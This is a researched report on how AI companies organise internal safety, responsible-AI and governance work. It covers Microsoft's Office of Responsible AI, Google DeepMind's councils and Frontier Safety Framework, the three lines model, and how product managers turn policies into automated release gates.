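# How AI developers and large technology companies staff their internal safety and governance work

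## The jobs that manage AI risk inside a company

Companies that develop AI employ people to find, limit and report the risks of their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train some of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. Microsoft, Google and Meta also build AI into widely used office software, search engines and social networks.

The work has two main branches. Responsible AI deals with harms such as unfairness, opacity, loss of privacy and unsafe output in AI products. Frontier safety deals with severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over the model.

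Outsiders know about these jobs mostly from company policies, job advertisements and academics' interviews with staff. The most detailed policies are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states what precautions it will take if a model becomes dangerously capable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down.

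### Who produces what

Safety researchers study how to make models behave as intended and how to tell whether they do. In a typical month, a researcher runs experiments, writes up a result or a training method, and passes it to the teams that will train the next model. Much of this work is not closely tied to a particular launch. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically describe open research directions rather than working precautions.

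Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and write a report on each one. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises the company's leaders. Anthropic's evaluators sent theirs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's framework. At Amazon, a result above the danger threshold goes to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, but seven of the twelve companies commit to no regular schedule. Between reports, evaluators mostly build tests and rerun them on unfinished models.

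Safeguards staff build and run the filters, monitoring and enforcement that limit misuse of a released model. They develop software, such as better detectors for particular kinds of abuse, and handle casework, such as deciding to close an account or telling research and product teams about a pattern of misuse. Some of these jobs are very narrow. *Safeguards Product Management Jobs*, a page on the recruitment site Inference Jobs, lists an analyst job at Anthropic that covers only radiological and nuclear harms and pays $245,000 to $285,000 a year.

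Responsible AI reviewers look for the more everyday harms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and found that designated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts now do work that individual volunteers used to start. Reviewers test whether a system treats some groups worse than others, help make its output explainable, and document how colleagues built and tested it. The results go to the product team, which has to make the changes. Some companies now include good documentation in reviewers' performance targets.

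A product manager decides what a product should do and in what order engineers build it, usually without managing those engineers. Each month, the product manager produces a ranked list of work, a set of requirements, and figures on how the last release did. For most product managers, risk is one item in a launch plan, but Anthropic also hires some whose product is its safeguards. It advertises a general post, *Product Manager, Safeguards*, and one for cyber misuse, *Product Manager, Safeguards (Cyber)* (2026). The person in the general post takes safeguards systems from first idea to deployment and works with researchers on detection tools and tests.

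Policy staff write rules and apply them to new products, and compliance staff check that colleagues follow them. A product policy manager at Anthropic assesses upcoming launches for safety risks and agrees on fixes with product, legal and engineering teams. Anthropic has also advertised for a Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead, a senior manager who keeps policies current, tests controls (the steps that reduce a risk), runs staff training and follows up on findings until they are resolved. The lead's dashboards and reports go to the Head of Integrity and Compliance, the company's wider leadership and its internal auditors.

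Internal auditors test whether controls work and report to the board, so that they do not depend on the managers whose work they examine. A company can have internal auditors without anyone auditing its AI risks. Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX* works in the internal audit team and reports on progress to the board and its audit committee. But the job is to check the computer systems behind the accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), the American law on financial reporting. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for involving internal audit in their frameworks.

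The board of directors reads reports from the rest of the company and responds with approvals, questions and, occasionally, refusals. OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee the right to demand reports and review decisions, and the full board may reverse those decisions. This arrangement is unusual; nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on board-level risk committees.

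### The three lines model

Many large organisations sort jobs like these with a scheme that spread through banking in the 2000s. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. The IIA (2020) revised it and shortened its name from "three lines of defense" to "three lines" because decisions about risk are also about seizing opportunities, according to the IIA's *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020).

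In the IIA's model, the first line is the managers who deliver the product and own its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security, law or compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of how well the other two are doing. The board decides how much risk the organisation will accept, delegates the work to management, and hires and fires the chief auditor. The IIA replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026 with a text aimed mainly at boards, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by the risk-software firm Protecht, finds no material change, and Mims's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) describes the same core structure.

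The lines are roles, though people often mistake them for departments. One team, or even one person, may hold duties from both the first and second lines. The IIA counts a risk specialist whose advice feeds into management's decisions as part of management, even if that specialist reports directly to the board. Auditors stay independent by making no management decisions, and they should not give assurance on any activity they have recently run.

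*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill these roles at an AI developer. Research and product leads would own the risks, under a chief scientist or chief technology officer. A risk team and the legal and compliance staff would advise and challenge them, and a chief risk officer would be accountable for the process. Internal audit would keep its usual role, though in 2022 medium-sized AI laboratories usually had no internal audit team. Schuett returned to the case for creating one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

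The technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, which hold many of the jobs described above, are hard to assign to a line. Schuett observed that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he was inclined not to give them the second-line role at all. Lawyers are also hard to place, because one who only writes opinions is in the second line, while one who has to make sure that the company complies is in the first. A person's line therefore depends more on what they can decide than on their job title.

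It is also unclear how well the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only audit. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. The model is useful for describing who does what, but its popularity is not strong evidence that it reduces risk.

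### One release decision, from the test to the board

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model in three weeks, and in a misuse test the model gives an unskilled tester real help with a cyberattack. Several developers have a rule for this situation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a specified capability, the company must put specified precautions in place before going further.

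The research lead responsible for the model acts first. Evaluators repeat the test, perhaps with better prompts and tools, because a determined attacker would use them. Safeguards engineers propose a filter, closer monitoring or access for approved customers only, and then test whether attackers can get around it. The product manager works out how each option would affect the launch date. Everyone involved up to this point has a reason to want the launch. They record all this in two documents, one on what the model can do and one on the safeguards that would contain it.

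Risk, legal and compliance staff then review the documents to check whether the test was hard enough, whether the result crosses the company's own threshold, and whether the proposed safeguards meet the framework's standard. At G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, the natural place for this review would be a standing board of four executives who cover responsible AI, technology risk and law. It was the only dedicated risk committee of managers that Stelling and colleagues found. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does comparable work, but the company's leaders may decide without it. Drawing on research on banks, Schuett points out that reviewers may not realise they see only what the product side has chosen to show them.

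The chief executive often then makes the yes-or-no decision. The written procedures for this step are fairly good. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for defining how they make such decisions, though many keep some discretion by using phrases such as "as appropriate".

Internal auditors examine the release gate, the required check a model must pass before launch, but they do not normally decide whether to launch or delay. They would ask whether the evaluators had tested the version that customers received, whether the promised filter was running on launch day, and who had signed any exception. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare this with auditing the model's behaviour directly. Direct tests give the strongest evidence of danger, but they can delay a release, and their results become outdated as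 attackers find new methods. An audit of the decision process costs less and stays valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so with either approach, an auditor on a yearly cycle would arrive after about three models had been released.

The directors come last, and their authority varies by company. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. OpenAI's board can overturn management's decision. Elsewhere, directors may simply receive a report. Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for most of what they know, which is his main reason for wanting auditors who report directly to the board. In this example, a board that heard only "the model passed with added safeguards" would have little reason to ask how bad the original score was.

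### Central, embedded and mixed teams

The three lines model does not specify where the specialists should sit. The IIA allows companies to blend first- and second-line roles or to separate them, and AI companies do both.

A central team is a safety or governance group separate from the teams that build models and products. It would probably apply the same standard to every product, and find it easier to say no because its manager's bonus does not depend on the launch. But because it is separate from the teams doing the building, it may hear of a project late, and it may lack the technical knowledge to dispute what engineers tell it, a problem that critics of the three lines model have long seen in banks.

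Embedded staff sit in a research or product team and report through it. They learn of a design while it is still easy to change, and they know the system well enough to suggest a fix that engineers will accept. In its framework, the chip maker NVIDIA presents this closeness as a strength and commits to building awareness of risk into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. However, embedded staff may come to share the team's goals. Schuett reports the same criticism of risk officers in finance, who worked too closely with the people making the profits and took on their appetite for risk.

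In the mixed form, a central office sets the rules and works through representatives in each product group. A representative knows the product and can call on the office when the product team resists, so in principle the company gets both local knowledge and a common standard. How well this works depends largely on who writes the representative's performance review and how many hours a week the role gets. Shared responsibility also creates gaps, since the office and the product group may each assume the other has dealt with a risk.

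These expected strengths and weaknesses are based on other industries and common sense, and nobody has tested them experimentally at an AI company. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that establishes a central function to coordinate all of a company's AI risk management. NVIDIA's came closest, scoring 50% because it gives teams authority to intervene but does not specify their exact roles.

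### Five questions to ask of any company

Two companies with similar organisation charts can treat the same warning quite differently. Five questions help to tell such companies apart.

1. Whom do the staff report to? A reviewer whose manager owns the launch date is in a weaker position than one with a route to the chief executive or the board. The IIA's model permits such a route for chief risk and compliance officers, and some financial regulators require it.

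2. What can they stop? Advising against a launch, delaying it and vetoing it are different powers. Stelling and colleagues could often not tell from a framework who held the final decision or a veto.

3. How many are they? A headcount means little until one sets it against the number of launches the staff must review, and a representative who gives the work an afternoon a week is not a full post.

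4. How long do the teams last? Reviewers need time to learn a system and to earn the trust of its engineers. When a company breaks up a team, its duties may pass to named successors or may quietly lapse, and the published policy can read the same in both cases.

5. Who outside the company checks them? G42 commits to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Outside evaluators also test models for several developers, but none of the twelve companies promises to let them report their findings without interference.

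## Microsoft and Google: central offices and review councils

Microsoft uses the mixed form of organisation on a large scale, with a permanent office and representatives in the product groups. Google relies more on councils of senior managers who also have other jobs, and since 2024 it has repeatedly moved its full-time responsibility staff between divisions. Both companies publish a lot about how they review AI products but little about who can reject a product.

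### Microsoft's Standard and the people who apply it

Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, leads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The office maintains a company-wide rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and reviews the uses of AI most likely to cause serious harm. Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and updated it in 2022. It issued requirements for generative AI in 2023 and later issued separate guidance on long-term memory, agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision) and other new features.

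Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). One chapter now covers teams that develop AI, and another covers teams that use other companies' AI products. Core requirements apply to every model, platform and application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, and chatbots that remember their users and hold open-ended personal conversations. A team building such a chatbot must use techniques to prevent it from behaving like a person and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Because the rules are separate, the office should be able to change the requirements for one kind of product without revising the whole Standard.

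The representatives, called responsible AI champions, work inside product groups, where they advise colleagues on the Standard and help them meet it day to day. Selected leaders in each division carry out policy changes and support the corporate vice-presidents who sit on the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. The company's responsible AI leaders also report to a board committee that covers environmental, social and public policy.

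This gives a champion somewhere to take a problem that the product team will not fix. But the council meets only quarterly, and Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 600 per quarter, so people below the council must make nearly all of those decisions.

It is hard to say how many people at Microsoft do this work. In May 2023, Smith put the number of people working on responsible AI at nearly 350, of whom 129 did so full time. The others, almost two-thirds of the total, combined it with other duties, as one would expect from a system of champions. Microsoft's newer figures are less useful here because they count people who have received training, which does not make them reviewers. The company reports that 99% of employees have completed a conduct course in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, and that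 more than 3,000 engineers joined workshops on threats to agents.

### From first questions to launch

A review starts with a short set of factual questions about the product, meant for people who are not experts in AI risk. Microsoft's internal software uses the answers to set a risk level and send the team a matching list of requirements. Product managers often create tools like this, which turn a policy into a release gate. In any such system, a careless or optimistic answer can give a risky product a lighter review, and Microsoft has added quality checks on the answers.

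Microsoft also requires a Sensitive Use review for products that could foreseeably have a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets health care first would qualify, as would cameras in public places that could discourage people from gathering. The Office of Responsible AI then works with the product team on what to change.

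The reviewers have handled over 1,900 of these cases since 2019, including more than 450 in the latest year. The subjects of these cases have changed quickly. Quinn, a writer for the technology news site DIGIT, reported that 77% of the cases in 2024 concerned generative AI. In the year to June 2026, more than 30% concerned agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% concerned systems Microsoft had built for a particular customer.

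Copilot Health, the part of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot where people can bring health questions, medical records and data from wearable devices, went through the whole process. Because health information is sensitive, it needed a Sensitive Use review, and the product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI to list what could go wrong. The two main risks they identified were that the chatbot might draw on poor sources and that it might answer before it had enough information. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about mild calf pain but does not mention a recent long-haul flight, a detail that could make the symptom much more serious.

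For the first risk, the team adopted the National Academy of Medicine's published method for judging the credibility of health sources and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. For the second, it designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted. Clinicians and safety specialists helped design automated tests. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, then judged the answers, and testers tried to provoke failures. In May 2026, Microsoft released the product to selected adults in the United States, the same kind of users it had studied beforehand.

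This sequence is sensible, but it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the office. A competent health team might have chosen good sources without being told to. Microsoft's account of the case includes no error rates, does not identify who approved the launch, and mentions no disagreement between the reviewers and the product team.

In other cases the safety work clearly limited what the product could do. A team testing Microsoft's first image generator, MAI-Image-1, found that a harmless request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, even though the request hadn't mentioned them. The team made the filter stricter to reduce the chance of worrying images of children, and accepted that it would block some innocent requests. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, also had a Sensitive Use review. Its team made the agent ask for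 approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user's first instructions had already given permission. Microsoft opened Cowork to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

Microsoft can give only a few products its closest scrutiny. Its AI Red Team, whose members attack systems to find their weaknesses, ran just over 100 operations in 2025. Even allowing for outside testers and for operations that covered several features at once, most of the 2,500 products and features probably launched without such testing. The company relies on automated measurement for much of the rest. Coverage of models is more certain. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) describes a review before release for every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI service and every model in Microsoft's own Phi family.

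Reviews before launch also miss problems. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log, which customers' administrators use to see who did what. Microsoft had kept a second set of records, searched more than 90 million log entries, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It then fixed the logging. This is a reason to judge a governance office partly by what happens after release, when it can learn from what others discover.

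In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI developers describe their safety practices, Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The Office of Responsible AI also keeps a list of restricted uses. Microsoft has clearly ruled out a use at least once. In 2022, along with the second version of the Standard, it retired tools that were supposed to read people's emotions from their faces. However, its yearly totals do not separate the cases reviewers refused from those they changed or passed.

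### The ethics and society team

Microsoft also used to have an ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers turn the company's AI principles into decisions about particular products. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the whole team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced it to about seven. According to Platformer, a vice-president told staff at the time of the reorganisation that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

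Microsoft replied that it remained committed to developing AI responsibly and that over six years it had increased the number of people doing this work in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It also praised the ethics and society team's work.

The report and Microsoft's reply can both be true, because a company can employ more people on responsible AI overall while losing those who did a particular job. An office that writes rules and reviews finished plans does not automatically replace specialists who help draw up those plans. Microsoft's reply about staff numbers therefore did not address most of the criticism, which was about the work the staff did. The criticism was sharper because Microsoft was then adding OpenAI's models to its main products.

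### Google's earlier disputes

Google's first prominent attempt at a review council was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders announced in March 2019 to advise the company on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council little more than a week after announcing it. The dispute was over membership, so it is almost no evidence of whether such a council could influence a product.

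The next dispute, in late 2020, was over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for doing so and said that if they were not met, she would agree on a date to leave. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, argued that the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

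Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. The two sides never agreed on the facts, but the disputes showed that other managers could stop the team from publishing under Google's name, even though the team could choose what to study. That limit matters a good deal because internal critics who have no power over a launch often rely on publication.

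A third change affected Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, which checked projects against the company's AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED story from early 2024, reported that Google had divided the team of about 30 soon after its founder, Jen Gennai, left her post as leader. A company spokesperson said that 90% of the team had moved to trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services, and that the other 10% had stayed where they were. Nobody appeared to have lost their job, but the much larger group's other work may take up the reviewers' time.

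That spring, Google also announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the models were built. It had already moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety. Google said the aim was clearer accountability, with one group near the models and another testing and policing products across the company.

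### Councils and launch forums at Google

Google DeepMind has two main safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI principles, and advises the teams involved. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council. Google DeepMind (2025) described the council's job as analysing risks and recommending safety measures.

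Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind, separate from the body that makes recommendations, approves new models. Products built on those models instead go through Google's launch software, central risk experts and several specialised forums. So a model that has passed DeepMind's review may need to pass another when a different part of Google puts it into a browser or an app. That seems right, because a model that is fairly safe in a chat window may be riskier when it can make purchases.

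The AGI Futures Council sits above these bodies. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It considers long-term opportunities and risks, and makes recommendations to management and the full board. Some directors therefore have more contact with the subject than a yearly briefing would give them, but the council does not approve individual launches.

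Full-time staff and outside specialists produce the evidence for all these meetings. The senior people in the forum can question it but could hardly produce it themselves. For Gemini 3, Google ran its own tests, gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research. It then published its reasons for judging the model safe to deploy. One internal group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, ran over 350 exercises in 2025 looking for harmful behaviour that standard tests might miss.

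### Who decides under the Frontier Safety Framework

For severe risks, Google also uses the procedure in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The latest version on DeepMind's public list is 3.1, published in April 2026. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, evaluators compare the model's abilities with two kinds of threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could, without extra precautions, raise the risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. A Tracked Capability Level is a lower threshold, for significant but not severe harm.

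If the model reaches neither, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches one, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the precautions are good enough. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, risky uses inside Google need the same approval.

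Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), when a model came close to a critical threshold, a body such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council would approve the response plan. These councils were only examples, so someone else could approve it instead. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, but it is a single paragraph that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to procedures for escalating a problem.

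A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomed the new thresholds in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) but called the governance section thin, saying it does not explain who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Launch Review forum probably fills much of this gap, since Google says the forum approves model releases. But Google does not say that the forum is the governance function, and it may not hear appeals.

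Whoever decides also has a lot of discretion. Google may consider what other public models can do, so if a rival has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google can reason that its own release adds little danger. This is a fair point about cause and effect, but it means that one careless developer can make it easier for others to justify a release. Google also says precautions should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Because this standard is so flexible, it matters a great deal who applies it and what else they are responsible for.

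### What changed in August 2026

In August 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its head. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as its head and reports to Pichai. He is in charge of frontier research, Gemini model development, and the teams behind the Gemini app.

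Neither message mentioned the safety councils or announced a new reporting line for safety staff. The immediate change was that Hassabis handed over day-to-day responsibility, though he can still advise. An objection that reaches the head of DeepMind now goes to the executive responsible for delivering Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London were shocked and that some wondered whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in California.

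A few weeks later, Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google planned the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation.

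Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. The worry about access is understandable, because Google moved responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the models.

The move's effect on the team's independence is less clear. In global affairs, the team no longer answers to the executive who has to deliver Gemini, so it is formally more independent of the developers. But the move creates a new conflict of interest, because global affairs has to defend Google to governments and the public and may not welcome a test result that would embarrass the company. The team may also have less information than before. So far the evidence consists of reported staff concerns, and there is no known case of the team missing a danger because of the move.

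It is also unclear what happened to the councils. King, who co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, was DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, and the responsibility team was the team that moved. If she or her successor now works in global affairs, the council has a member from outside the lab. If DeepMind instead filled the seat from its own management, the council has lost a link to the people who run the tests.

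### An office compared with a council

A standing office is usually faster at routine work. Microsoft's reviewers take new cases every week, and most of these would face a long delay if they had to wait for vice-presidents to meet. A council can be quicker in a real dispute because it includes the people who control the budget and the launch date. Google's Launch Review forum has to keep up with model releases, so it probably works more like a standing office than the advisory councils do.

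A central office reviewer who has assessed dozens of health products will recognise a familiar mistake in the next one and can tell the team how others fixed it. Council members often know more about the technology or the business. Legg has worked on AGI for many years, and few compliance officers know as much as he does about how an advanced model might escape control. But council members with other jobs have little time to prepare. At the time of version 2.0, Tom Lue was both DeepMind's general counsel and its head of governance, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Someone in that position needs staff who can read the test results closely and are willing to report bad news.

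The power to refuse projects is harder to compare. A chief operating officer can stop a project that a champion could only object to. A central office's power comes mostly from the executives who back it, and Microsoft's depends on whether Smith and Scott will support a reviewer against a product group. Senior managers on a council have their own power, but they are also responsible for releasing products. In terms of the three lines model, they both own the risk and oversee it.

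A central office backed by a council looks like the better arrangement for a company that launches thousands of features a year. The office can handle the volume, and the council can settle the few cases where a product group will not accept the office's decision. Microsoft has roughly this structure. Google has the senior bodies and many specialists, but the specialists have changed divisions so often that their part in launch decisions is hard to trace. The best test of either company would be a count of the launches its reviewers delayed or refused, with the reasons.

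## Product managers for machine learning platforms

Microsoft conducts about 600 reviews a quarter, so it cannot give every AI product the attention that Copilot Health received. Software has to do much of the checking, and the product manager for the company's machine learning platform often decides what it checks. The platform is the shared internal software that teams use to train, test, deploy and monitor their models.

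Most of a machine learning platform product manager's customers are colleagues. One team may build film recommendations while another answers customers' emails, but both need to store versions of a model, compare them and deploy the better one. The product manager finds out which needs the teams share, decides what the platform's engineers should build next, and persuades people to use it. Netflix's *Machine Learning Platform Product Manager, Training* covers everything from acquiring data to rolling out a model, and measures success by how widely teams adopt the platform and how productive its developers are.

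### Why defaults matter

A platform's default settings apply to every team that doesn't change them. If the platform records a model's answers by default, nearly every team will have records to search when something goes wrong. If teams have to find the option and turn it on, careless teams often won't, even though they need it more than careful teams do. A single change to the platform can therefore affect teams that reviewers don't have time to visit.

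Microsoft has advertised for a manager to lead a platform meant to make AI "reliable and accountable by default". A product team would connect its system once and then get activity records, tests before and after launch, safety dashboards and alerts. The platform would also combine those records with red-teaming results, so a team could see if an old weakness had returned. Some platform managers' decisions have effects well beyond their own company. Microsoft's *Principal Product Manager*, for example, works on Azure services that both Microsoft's own products and outside developers use.

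A mistake in a platform default affects every product that uses it. If a shared filter works badly in Arabic, all of those products have the same weakness, and teams that trusted the filter may have dropped their own checks. A platform feature therefore needs more testing than a feature in a single product.

A platform's defaults also apply only on that platform. Many customers reach Anthropic's models through other companies' clouds, and Anthropic's *Product Manager, Multi-Cloud Trust & Safety* plans how data retention, automated review, human review and enforcement should work there. Inside a company, a team in a hurry can run a model on its own servers, where the platform's defaults don't apply.

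### From a written rule to a release gate

Suppose a company has a rule that customer-service models must not reveal one customer's personal data to another. A team could agree with the rule but not know how to follow it. The product manager has to turn the rule into software that works for dozens of teams.

The work starts in the model registry, the platform's list of models and their versions. Before a team can deploy a model, it must create an entry that gives the model's owner, training data and purpose, and says whether the model can access customer records. If the team wrongly answers that it can't, the privacy check never runs. Microsoft's opening questionnaire has a similar weakness. A better design fills in what it can automatically, so that a model with permission to read the customer database always gets the check.

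The platform then runs the evaluations that the entry requires. For this rule, it might put made-up customer records in a test database and send the model thousands of messages that try to extract them. Privacy specialists and engineers would probably write the test, while the product manager decides which teams must run it and how long it may take. Some product managers do more of the technical work themselves. Microsoft AI's *Principal Product Manager, AI Model Security* builds evaluations and tracks figures such as the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions).

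A test also needs a threshold and enough messages to check it. Suppose the company accepts no more than one leak per 1,000 hostile messages. If a model leaks at exactly that rate, a test of 100 messages will find no leaks about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the team needs roughly 3,000 messages without a leak. If a product manager cuts the test to 100 messages because engineers dislike waiting, the written threshold stays the same, but passing the test is little evidence that the model meets it.

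Some teams will fail the test and still have a good reason to go ahead, perhaps because only five employees will use the model. Without a way to get an exception, they will be tempted to avoid the platform altogether. Each exception needs an approver outside the team, a written reason and an expiry date. Counting the exceptions is also useful, because if a third of releases need one, either the test is badly designed or the approver is too lenient.

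The approval record stores the version the platform tested, the results and who accepted the remaining risk. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind for data. A product manager enters the data request, the licence terms and how the data was collected. Once the request is approved, its number is added to the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can find it. An internal auditor could use a similar record for models to check that customers received the version that passed.

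Monitoring can catch problems that the test missed. The platform might sample live conversations, count suspected leaks and alert the model's owner when the number rises. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Safety Measurement* decides which harms to measure in released products, as well as where and how to measure them, and reports the company's main safety metric to senior leaders. The *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments* at OpenAI has a harder monitoring problem, because some customers do not allow the company to retain their data and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

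Rollback returns users to an earlier version, but it cannot recover data that has already leaked. It works only if the older version is still available and someone on duty has the authority to restore it without waiting for the person who wanted the launch. The product manager also has to decide whether an alert should trigger a rollback automatically. Automatic rollback is faster, but a false alarm can then interrupt a working service.

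OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* keeps people moving through these steps, tracking risks, precautions, monitoring plans and decision points from early planning to a review after launch. The role is mainly coordination, but it overlaps with a product manager's job because it also involves turning lessons from past launches into better automated safeguards.

### What a gate saves and what it misses

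Companies automate this work to save reviewers' time. At a hypothetical company that makes 300 releases a quarter, six hours of manual review per release would take 1,800 hours, or full-time work for three or four people. If an automated gate passed 90% of releases and sent the other 30 to reviewers, the manual work would take 180 hours.

The gate will make mistakes. If 2% of the 270 releases it passes each quarter are harmful, about five harmful releases go out without human review. Reviewing all 270 would take another 1,620 hours, or about 300 hours for each harmful release caught, even if the reviewers missed none.

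Whether the review time is justified depends on the harm it would prevent. Few companies would spend 300 hours, about two months of one person's work, to stop a clumsy meeting summary, but preventing a leak of medical records could justify it. The product manager therefore needs a list of releases that a person always reviews, however safe the software rates them.

For the rest, the manager could send more releases to human reviewers by lowering the risk score that triggers a review. Sending 20% instead of 10% would take another 180 hours. The extra 30 reviews might catch most of the five harmful releases if the score ranks risk well, but would catch fewer than one on average if it ranks these releases no better than chance. The manager cannot tell which is true without checking some of the releases that the gate passed.

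Random sampling can estimate how often the gate is wrong, though slowly. Suppose reviewers check 27 of the 270 releases each quarter, chosen at random, which takes 162 hours. If 2% of the releases are harmful, reviewers have only about a 40% chance of finding even one that quarter, so sampling is a poor way to stop harm directly. After a year they would have checked 108 releases, and there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that they had found no harmful ones. A manager who loosened the gate after one clean year could be making a serious mistake.

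Reviewers can learn more by sampling heavily from new kinds of product, as long as they correct for this when estimating the overall rate. They should also look for changes in how teams use the gate. If large releases always get a manual review, some teams will split them into smaller ones.

The company must then decide how to use the 1,620 hours it has saved. It could spend another 54 hours on each of the 30 flagged releases or employ fewer reviewers. Meta has already automated part of its risk review, so this is a practical question. The product manager can say how many hours the gate saves but will rarely control the reviewers' budget.

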